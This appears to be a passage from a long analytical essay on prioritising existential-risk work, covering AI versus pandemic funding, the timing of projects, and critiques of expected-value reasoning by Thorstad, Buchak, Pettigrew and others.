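The 2015 model covers disasters that reduce consumption but kill no one. Martin and Pindyck (2017) extended it in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* to disasters that kill part of the population. They put a price on lost lives using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death or require to accept them. For example, if people would each pay $900 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $9 million. Estimates are typically three to ten times what a person consumes in a lifetime.

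The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer works in this model, because a deadly catastrophe kills some people and leaves others alive. A government instead has to calculate total welfare for every possible set of threats to end. In the main example, a virus strikes with a 2% chance each year and kills an average of 5% of people. Nuclear terrorism has a 4% chance each year and lowers consumption by an average of 5.5%. With *η* at 2, society would give up 27% of consumption to end the virus threat, 15% to end nuclear terrorism and 36% to end both. If ending each threat costs 5%, it is best to end both, as it is for most of the other values tested.

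The threats of pandemics and deep recessions make each other worse. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) estimated that Americans should be willing to give up about 10% of consumption to end pandemics, even in a scenario based on the past century's fairly low risk. About 40% of that amount is due to the separate threat of deep recessions, which would leave the survivors poorer.

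Extinction differs from the pandemics in this model. In the dynamic version, each pandemic kills a share of the people then alive, so some always survive. The loss is also proportional to the number of deaths, so the last 1% of humanity counts for no more than any other 1%. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars directly challenges that assumption.

The dollar value placed on lives is also unreliable at this scale. Martin and Pindyck note that, at their main figure for the value of a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. They warn that adding up what individuals would pay to avoid small risks overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of people.

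For extinction, the main interaction also runs the other way, so removing one risk makes removing another more valuable. In the running example, removing background risk gains 2.4 points if AI risk stays at 20%, but 3.0 points if AI risk falls to zero. Suppose society considers background work worth its cost only if it gains at least 2.7 points. The work is then not worthwhile on its own, but it is worthwhile as part of a plan that also removes AI risk. In the 2015 model, a project that is not worthwhile on its own never belongs in the best set.

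According to Ng (2016), a higher chance of extinction can make people either more or less willing to pay to reduce it, depending on the conditions. A high risk lowers the benefit of removing any one danger, because another may kill everyone. But it also gives people less reason to save their money, because they may not survive to spend it.

The 2015 rule doesn't apply to extinction, but its general lesson of comparing whole sets of projects does. The part about costs matters mainly to governments, because a private funder spends far too little to make society noticeably poorer.

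### Concentrating on AI or keeping a portfolio

Some longtermists, people who believe that most moral value lies in the far future, argue that nearly everyone who shares their aims should work on AI. They reject spreading effort across a portfolio of causes because they think no other cause has as large an upside and downside. They expect AI work to remain much better than the next best option even after its returns diminish.

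Advocates of focusing on AI also doubt that other catastrophes would kill everyone. About 1,000 survivors might be enough to rebuild the population, and routine genetic sequencing could reveal a hidden disease before it spread everywhere. One advocate estimated that about 95% of longtermists should work on AI, assuming that returns stay roughly linear for the first few thousand people.

Much of the argument depends on that assumption. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the effort removes the same share of either risk, giving AI 95% of the budget is right when AI risk is 20% and the other risk is about 1.3%. Cotra's ranges of 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology give AI between 89% and 98% of the total. Ord thinks AI is about three times as dangerous as biology, which gives AI roughly three-quarters. These figures support putting most resources into AI, but they also leave biosecurity between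 2% and about a quarter of the total.

Other catastrophes can still harm the long-term future. If civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse, the collapse destroys a tenth of the future's expected value. The survivors might also handle the AI transition worse than we would. Critics of biosecurity sometimes ask for a detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone. Researchers have good reason not to publish one, since it could help an attacker, so the lack of a public account is poor evidence that the danger is tiny.

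For a funder who only wants the highest chance of survival, uncertainty about which risk matters most isn't enough on its own to justify a portfolio, though supporters of portfolios often appeal to it. Suppose the addressability of background risk in the linear example is equally likely to be 0.010 or 0.038. Its average is still 0.024, so the best division is still 71–29. Uncertainty does support a more even split if the funder dislikes gambling on one approach, or can learn from early spending and adjust later.

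AI work may have benefits beyond survival, such as improving the future that follows a successful transition. The model can include these by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future. Making that future 2.5% more valuable is worth as much as raising the chance of a successful transition from 80% to 82%. This strengthens the case for AI work that would improve the future, but not for work that would only prevent extinction. A better future also makes it more important to survive pandemics, because humanity has to survive them to reach it.

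The strongest case for spreading resources across several risks comes from diminishing returns, and it applies to funders and workers as a group rather than to each individually. A small donor can give everything to whichever risk is furthest below its ideal share of the total. The donor should also consider how others will react. If a large foundation responds to a $1 million gift for biosecurity by moving $1 million of its own from biosecurity to AI, the gift has in effect gone to AI.

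A person can't easily split a career among several risks, and people are less interchangeable than dollars. Advocates of concentrating on AI point out that the field needs managers, writers, fundraisers and people with political influence as well as programmers, so even a biologist could find a useful job there. But a virologist who becomes an average manager at an AI organisation gives up a rare skill. If the community has already divided its effort well between AI and pandemics, an extra person of average ability does about as much good on either, so even a modest advantage in one field is enough to decide which to work on.

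## Deciding which risks to work on now and which to leave for later

A programme can achieve far more than another with the same cost and work if it starts sooner. In the running example, suppose a successful AI transition in year 10 ends background risk, and a programme needs four years of preparation before it removes all of it. If the programme starts today, it protects humanity for six years and raises the chance of survival by 1.4 percentage points. If it starts five years from now, it protects humanity for one year and raises the chance by only 0.2 points.

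Delaying safety research for the AI transition does no such harm, as long as the research finishes in time. Nobody faces the transition risk before year 10, so a technique finished in year 9 helps as much as one finished in year 2. The later work may be better, because researchers will know more about the AI they have to make safe. But this assumes that people know when the transition will happen, which they don't.

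### Preparing for risks that might come early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should favour risks that might come early. Many people will have time to prepare for a distant risk, but only those working today can prepare for one that comes soon. Since few people will have worked on the early risk, each extra person makes a bigger difference.

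With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work today is proportional to

*p* × *n* ÷ *r*

where *p* is the chance that humanity will have to face the risk, *n* is how well people can aim their work at it today, and *r* is the total work they will have done on it by the time it arrives.

Suppose risk A has a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years and otherwise never arrives. Risk B can't arrive before year 30 and has an 80% chance of arriving then. The two are equally deadly and equally hard to solve, people can aim their work equally well at both, and 100 people work on each.

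| Assumption | Person-years on A by year 5 | Person-years on B by year 30 | Value of extra work on A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields stay the same size | 500 | 3,000 | 1.5 times |
| Both fields grow by 10% a year | 610 | 16,400 | 6.7 times |
| The same growth, with an AI transition in year 10 | 610 | 16,400 | 17 times |

Risk B is four times as likely as Risk A, but extra work on A is worth more in every row. The last row allows for the chance that humanity never has to face B. In the running example, humanity has a 78% chance of getting through the first ten years and the transition. If a successful transition halves the danger from B, the chance of facing B falls from 80% to 31%.

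These results assume that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that early work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% ahead today is still 1% ahead when the risk arrives. Under that assumption, the arrival date doesn't matter, and the value of extra work depends on *p* divided by the work people have done so far. If people had done equal amounts on A and B, extra work on B would be worth four times as much as extra work on A. So a project that only produces research should probably target A, while one that brings new people into a field may do more good on B.

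Cotton-Barratt applied both models to AI safety, comparing AI arriving within twenty years of 2015 with AI arriving in the following fifty. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that people could target work on early AI 1.5 times as well, and that later AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Under one model, which multiplies these numbers, preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI. Under the other, preparing for later AI was about one and a half times as valuable.

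The researchers disagreed widely. In the first model, preparing for early AI is about an eighth as valuable as preparing for later AI if we combine all their lowest answers, and about 150 times as valuable if we combine all their highest. Cotton-Barratt drew only the weak conclusion that people should probably pay more attention to early AI. He suspected that fear of embarrassment was holding them back, since somebody who spends twenty years preparing for AI to arrive early will look foolish if it doesn't, even if the preparation was sensible.

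It no longer seems unlikely that AI will arrive soon, and many more people are now preparing for that. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord urged governments and academics to do more in case it does. But he thought the people already working on the AI transition might have gone too far, betting on an early arrival rather than insuring against one.

### Which kinds of work to do first

Even for a single risk, some kinds of work are better done early and others late. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that another risk was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. People who start later can avoid some of these mistakes.

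Ord gives several reasons to do other work early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues, so its course is best corrected soon. Training and better management help for longer if they come at the start. Recruitment can grow a field exponentially, because new members recruit others. Research may also have stages that people can't do at the same time, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord is least certain about this reason, because he doesn't know how many years the stages would take.

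He thought these effects could be large enough to make research on a specific risk less than a tenth as valuable now as later, and recruiting people or improving a field's direction ten times as valuable now as later. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. He made an exception for the early research needed to find out whether a risk is credible and to persuade academics and donors to take it seriously.

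This advice depended on having time. Ord cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. He suggested that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. If a field grows by 20% a year, that takes about 25 years. Ten years of growth would turn the hour into about six, and three years would turn it into less than two. Nearsightedness also matters less as the transition approaches, because researchers can study systems more like the ones they need to make safe. Both are reasons to do more of the specific research now.

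Slow projects can still be worthwhile. In 2026 Ord put the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five. On that estimate, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who puts the chance at 65% would cut the book's estimated value by about two-thirds. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for AI.

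Funders can invest their money and spend it later, but Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that they should probably spend more on AI safety now. Money that donors plan to spend later may also be lost. The paper names the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022.

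The best date to plan for may also depend on what a person can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it multiplies how much someone could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one. In its two sets of estimates, that future is about 30–50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a tiny group is less likely to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

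Forethought's researchers think experienced people who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders may do better to plan for around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The researchers admit they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made the estimates on another day. The distinction between workers and funders is more convincing than the estimates, because it depends mostly on how quickly each can act.

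### Which problems can wait for AI

AI could do some of the later work itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss the view that people should prepare only for alignment and leave every other problem to superintelligence. They accept part of this view, because if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, searching for drugs without it today helps only the patients who need them before then.

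But they think people should start now if any of these is true:

- **The problem arrives before AI can solve it.** A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power if that group controlled it.
- **The chance to solve it will disappear.** Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons that may last for decades. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.
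- **Early work would bring useful AI help sooner, or to more of the people who need it.** Researchers can collect the data that a specialised AI will need, and governments can change purchasing rules that would stop officials from using it.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China could each promise to share power and resources if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that promise.

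MacAskill and Moorhouse put advanced nanotechnology among the problems that can mostly wait, because they expect it to come late in the period of rapid progress. They would still like a few people to become experts in it.

Leaving a problem for AI to solve later is a gamble if that help might not come. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on the problem as humans before the answer is needed, and a 50% chance that it will do none. With logarithmic returns, extra human work today keeps about half the value it would have without AI help. If the chance of AI help is 90%, it keeps about 11%. A project that is several times better than the alternatives can still be worth doing now after the first discount, but few projects are good enough to be worth doing now after the second.

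### Applying the test to four risks

**AI alignment** can't wait for aligned AI, because people need to solve it before they can trust the AI's help. Parts of it may be able to wait until weaker systems can help. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on what AI strategy researchers can postpone, recommends leaving much of the work on aligning superintelligence until AI has increased humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold. It gives a rough guess of five years for this, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Until then, researchers should study how earlier systems could go wrong and make them reliable enough to help.

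This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on those earlier systems doing sound research. If their research is convincing but wrong, people will reach the hardest part of the problem with little time left. The essay recommends doing a small amount of work on the postponed questions now, in case the plan fails.

For **pandemic defence**, whether to start now depends on the kind of work. *Which questions can't we punt?* leaves open whether the biological risk from AI will become severe before AI greatly expands research. People can stockpile respirators, install air filters and build vaccine factories without waiting for better AI. These projects resemble the programme with four years of preparation, which loses most of its value if it starts five years late. But designing a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet is a good task to leave to AI, provided the factories are ready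 to make it.

**Nuclear war** could also happen in any year before the transition. Communication between rival governments and limits on weapons therefore deserve attention now, especially if the approach of advanced AI makes governments more afraid of each other. AI may later provide better ways to check that countries keep their promises, so some research on verification can wait. But a solution may need years of thought as well as new technology. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord mentioned the idea of sawing weapons in half in view of the other side's spy planes, and said people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

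Asteroids are the best risk to leave for later. If the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per century, waiting ten years carries a risk of about one in a million. Defences based on today's ideas would do little to lower that risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, none of the deflection methods proposed so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. AI could help design better ones. Astronomers should still keep searching the sky, because even an excellent defence would work only with enough warning.

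### Whether all other work should wait

Some people argue that nearly all work outside AI should wait. They expect AI to change technology, politics and prices so much that today's plans will be obsolete. On this view, donors should save their money and choose new projects after those changes.

For existential risks, this only makes sense if a successful transition leaves some risk to reduce. The table shows how much of the possible gain in the running example would still be available to a funder who waited:

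| Residual risk | Gain from removing background risk before the transition | Gain from removing it after the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 points | None |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 9.8 points |
| 100% | 1.8 points | 18.4 points |

If aligned AI ends every other danger, money saved until afterwards can't reduce existential risk. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that AI will eliminate pandemics and that donors should save money to fight them later. If the residual risk after the transition to aligned AI is above about 11%, most of the possible gain comes after the transition, and saving looks more attractive.

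The gains in the last column also depend on what the saved money can buy later. If AI makes the world much richer, governments may spend so much on the remaining risks that one donor's savings add almost nothing, whereas the same donation today might double the budget of a neglected field. This gives a donor worried about pandemics a strong reason to spend at least some of the money now.

Much of the work on AI could also become obsolete, which would count against it. Future AI may use different methods, come from different companies, and be subject to new laws. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that transformers, the design behind today's language models, had not existed nine years earlier. A safety technique that works only on current models could become useless sooner than a filter that removes germs from the air.

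This reply defeats the claim that uncertainty favours AI work in general, but AI safety research is still harder to postpone than pandemic work. It can prevent a failure only if people do it before the transition, whereas people can resume pandemic work after a successful transition if any danger remains. People in both fields can respond to the uncertainty by choosing work that applies broadly, such as research that would help with many kinds of AI or protection that works against many diseases.

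Stopping and restarting a field has a drawback, though. If donors stop funding pandemic research until AI arrives, the specialists will find other jobs, and there may be nobody left who knows enough to judge the AI's advice.

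## Where simple expected-value comparisons mislead

The running example stops after a hundred years. Many people who work on existential risk care about a much longer future, and argue that even a tiny reduction in risk does more good than almost anything else because so many lives could follow. They usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. These calculations can be badly wrong when they leave out the risks humanity will face later.

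### When a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. Its value takes four steps to work out:

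1. Let *V* be the value of the future as seen from today. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* and then faces the same prospects again, so *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*).
2. Solving this gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth *v* + *V*, or *v*/*r*.
3. The project lowers the risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, which raises the chance of surviving by *fr*.
4. The project is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

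Halving this century's risk yields the same expected gain whether the risk is high or low. At a 20% risk per century, halving it this century adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. At 2%, it adds one point, and survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

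That value is still large, but limited. A project that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth is worth about a trillionth of the value of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%, because humanity is likely to last much longer afterwards. Thorstad also considered a case in which later centuries are more valuable. If the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, the twentieth 400 times, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 times as much as this century at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much at 20%. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every century forever is worth just five-ninths of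 a century at 20%.

### What changes if the risk later falls

The result is very different if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level *r*ₗ. The safe period is worth *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, which Thorstad calls *V*(safe). Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V*(safe)

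The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *v*. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century, safety is worth almost 10,000 centuries, so a small extra chance of reaching it is worth a great deal.

This table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is now 20%:

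| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

A temporary period of high risk must also be short for reducing the risk now to be so valuable. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should do almost anything to improve their odds. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

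In the running example, the perils last only ten years. Without the 100-year limit, the value of AI safety work depends almost entirely on residual risk:

| Residual risk | Average years of survival after a successful transition | Years gained by cutting AI risk from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 330 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 3,300 | 32 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 320 |
| 0.1% | 330,000 | 3,200 |

The argument that AI safety work is overwhelmingly valuable therefore depends on aligned AI, or something else, lowering the other risks to almost nothing. Reducing them by about 30% was enough to put AI work ahead of background work over a hundred years, but it is far too small a reduction to support this argument.

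A very low residual risk also makes surviving until the transition extremely valuable. At a residual risk of 1%, preventing one percentage point of pandemic risk before year 10 adds about 270 years, compared with 320 for a point of AI risk. Thorstad's model therefore matters much more for comparing existential risks with problems such as malaria than for comparing existential risks with each other.

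Over this long horizon, lowering the residual risk can be worth even more. If residual risk is 10%, removing all AI risk adds about 650 years, while permanently halving the residual risk adds about 2,600. But Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risks in the distant future. Shaping the AI that emerges from the transition may be the only realistic way to reduce them.

### Replies to Thorstad

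Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a time of perils and finds none convincing. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than the spending removes them. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI that could follow them.

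He leaves out the argument from AI, which matters most here, because he says in a footnote that it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. Commenting on *Summary* (Harris, 2023), a forum digest of the paper, Larks objected that AI was the main reason people believe in a time of perils, so rejecting the other arguments did little to refute that belief. Another commenter, titotal, replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that the idea of an aligned AI fixing everything forever was unproven.

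Thorstad's formulas show that the case for astronomical value needs a time of perils, but Larks is right that Thorstad's doubts about whether one exists don't cover the argument from AI. Bernard tests that argument more directly with 18 premises, which give only limited support for believing it.

Commenters also disagreed about how much aligned AI would need to achieve. Jeremy Gillen argued that it should reduce other risks permanently. titotal answered that if AI permanently halved a 20% risk per century, the future would be worth nine centuries instead of four, a good result but far from astronomical. Wei Dai then asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, it will face no surprises from new technology, and it can build defences against every danger it knows. A permanent risk would require a threat with no practical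 defence, and Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

Dai's argument is a good reason to doubt that risk stays constant for millions of years. It doesn't show that humanity will reach that stage soon, and the table above shows how much a long delay matters.

The best reply is that nobody has to be sure the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries. This is a strong answer to anyone who is certain the risk is constant, but more than 99% of the value comes from the 10% possibility. The debate was still open in May 2025, when Mathers (2025) asked other forum users *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

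### Cumulative risk and the risks a programme leaves alone

The same issue affects published estimates. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. Multiplying that total by the risk reduction, 10⁻⁸, gives the hundred million.

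Thorstad calls this misleading because it concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in those billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average no more than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a similar example, in which a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

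Bostrom's figure would be right, though, if the risk disappeared after this century. Removing a millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk would then save a hundred million lives on average. So this dispute also depends on whether later risks will fall.

Thorstad's other main complaint is that estimates for one risk often leave out all the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which ignores every other extinction risk. In one version, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20% per century and assumed the programme would reduce only this century's risk, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. By comparison, good global health charities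 can save a year of life for about $100.

The other risks this century don't cause most of this increase. Here is the cheaper end of the range, with the total risk at 20% this century in every row and only the later risk changing:

| Total risk in each later century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | $36,000 |
| 1% | $1,800 |
| 0.1% | $180 |
| None for a million years | $18 |

A biosecurity programme can therefore be excellent value even in a very dangerous century, provided the danger is temporary. But its supporters have to argue that the danger is temporary, which was an unstated assumption in the original estimate.

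Thorstad also criticises these estimates for assuming that the population stays large. He cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that low birth rates will leave at most 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. So few future births would greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction, but by the same proportion for AI as for pandemics.

### Average inputs and average results

Even a calculation that includes every risk can give the wrong answer if it uses one best guess for each input. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of future lives separately from the frequency of biological catastrophes. Thorstad points out that the two are connected, because a future with frequent catastrophes will probably have fewer people in it.

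The running example shows how such a connection can change a ranking. Suppose a successful transition ends background risk, and a funder can pay for an AI programme or for a programme that halves background risk before the transition. The funder thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI risk is high and the AI programme achieves little. If it is easy, AI risk is low and the AI programme removes much more of it.

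| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Calculated from average inputs | Average of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | 5% | 20% | |
| Share removed by the AI programme | 2% | 18% | 10% | |
| Gain from the AI programme | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from the background programme | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

The background programme does more good in both cases, so the funder should choose it. The AI programme looks much better with average inputs, but those inputs describe a world where AI is fairly dangerous and the programme is fairly effective, and the funder doesn't believe we live in that world.

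Using average inputs can also underestimate the programme's gain. If visible danger made companies more willing to adopt safety techniques, the programme might remove 18% of a 35% risk but only 2% of a 5% risk. Its average gain would then be 3.1 percentage points, whereas multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives 1.9.

Averaging can mislead even when only one input is uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, considers two estimates of the yearly risk of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first gives 0.055%, which implies only about 1,800 years.

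The remedy is to calculate the full result for each possible world, then average the results. A Monte Carlo model does this, but it still gives the wrong answer if it samples correlated inputs independently.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Averaging results correctly worsens another problem, which is that a few extreme possibilities can dominate the average. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Expected value favours the project because it saves 10,000 lives on average, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

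Expected-value comparisons can favor a project with a tiny chance of success, because somebody can always describe a future valuable enough to make up for the low probability. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a trillion, and it is usually just as easy to imagine an equally small chance that the project does enormous harm, so the choice depends on which possibility somebody happened to think of.

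Ignoring small chances doesn't work either. If 10,000 donors could each lower existential risk by one in a million, together they could lower it by one percentage point. If each donor ignored effects that small, none of them would act and the risk would not fall.

It also matters where a small probability comes from. A one-in-a-million chance that a donation prevents an AI catastrophe can come from a 20% risk and a realistic estimate of what the money buys, much like the small chance that one vote decides an election. But nobody has observed anything like a future with 10³⁶ people, so giving it a one-in-a-million chance is a guess. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. If he is right, the case for reducing existential risk doesn't need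 tiny probabilities, although arguments that use extreme population figures may still depend on them.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to choose an option with a lower expected value because it is safer. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies her theory of risk to donations. Her method starts with the value of the worst outcome, then multiplies each possible improvement on it by a weight instead of its probability and adds the results. A cautious person might use the square of the probability as the weight. For that person, a 50% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody is worth as much as saving 25 people for certain.

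Buchak compares three programmes with equal expected value. One makes ordinary life slightly better for certain, one makes a disaster less likely, and one makes a wonderful outcome more likely. A risk-averse donor ranks preventing the disaster first, because that helps in the worst case, and the chance of a wonderful outcome last.

Pettigrew (2022) uses the same theory in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* and reaches a disturbing result. He considers four futures: a long happy one, a mediocre one, early extinction, and a long miserable one. The happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10 million chance, and the miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. Expected value favours preventing extinction because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable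 one.

With moderate risk aversion, however, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. In the model, working towards a peaceful end to humanity therefore scores higher than preventing extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether this counts against the model's moral assumptions, but expects many readers to think it does. They have good reason to, since a theory that recommends ending humanity because of a 1-in-10-million possibility probably contains a mistake.

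Buchak and Pettigrew get different answers because the worst case in Buchak's example is the disaster that the programme prevents, while Pettigrew includes a future worse than extinction. For a risk-averse funder, the possibility of such a future strengthens the case for AI work that prevents permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

Pettigrew's result is also fragile. It holds whatever the chance of early extinction, but at the milder level of risk aversion it reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed. It also reverses if the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish the two.

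Pettigrew further argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously for others, because most of the people affected dislike risk. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives a counterexample. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both are risk-averse and would refuse the flip. Pettigrew's method recommends it because the method is based only on total welfare, which rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. Recommending a gamble that everyone affected would refuse is hard to reconcile with respecting their attitudes to risk.

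One alternative is to work out how each person would value the gamble and add up the results. Mogensen shows that this doesn't work for the distant future, because our choices affect who will exist, and someone who never exists has no level of welfare. This undermines the argument that everybody must be cautious on behalf of future people, but a funder can still be cautious for other reasons.

### When the probabilities themselves are unclear

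Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Buchak represents an unclear probability as a set of possible values and calculates the expected value for each. A cautious donor gives more weight to the lowest expected value than to the highest.

Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a disaster by between 0 and 2 percentage points, and the disaster would destroy 100 units of value. The programme is then worth between 0 and 2 units. A donor who gives three-quarters of the weight to the low end values it at 0.5 units, and so prefers a health programme that is certain to gain 1 unit. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours proven charities over work on existential risk, while risk aversion can favour preventing disasters. For a donor with both attitudes, the choice depends on which is stronger.

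Either attitude can also justify dividing a donation. Suppose two projects rely on opposite theories, so exactly one will succeed, and each is equally likely to. Every $100 gains 2 units if given to the successful project and 1 if given to the other. Giving $200 to one project gains either 2 or 4 units, while splitting it gains 3 for certain, so a risk-averse donor prefers the split. But if everybody else already funds one of the projects, the same donor should give everything to the other, because that makes the overall result less risky.

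### Choosing without a single ranking

Since no single number can settle these disputes, a funder can compare choices under several models. This table does so for the running example. The options cost the same, and background work keeps its effect for all hundred years, which is generous to it:

| Residual risk | Cut AI risk by 10% | Cut background risk by 10% | Cut each by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
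| 0% | 1.94 points | 0.23 points | 1.09 points |
| 50% | 1.70 points | 1.13 points | 1.42 points |
| 100% | 1.48 points | 1.81 points | 1.65 points |

A funder who picks AI work does at most 0.33 points worse than the best option in any row. The equal split can do 0.85 points worse, and background work 1.71. AI work is therefore the safest choice here, though not always the best, and dividing the money doesn't automatically make a plan more robust.

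The answer depends on the cost estimates. If the same money could cut background risk by 20% instead of 10%, background work would gain about 0.5, 2.3 and 3.7 points in the three rows. Its largest shortfall would then be about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for AI work. A funder should repeat the comparison with every cost estimate they find credible, and treat the options as tied if small changes in the estimates keep reversing the answer.

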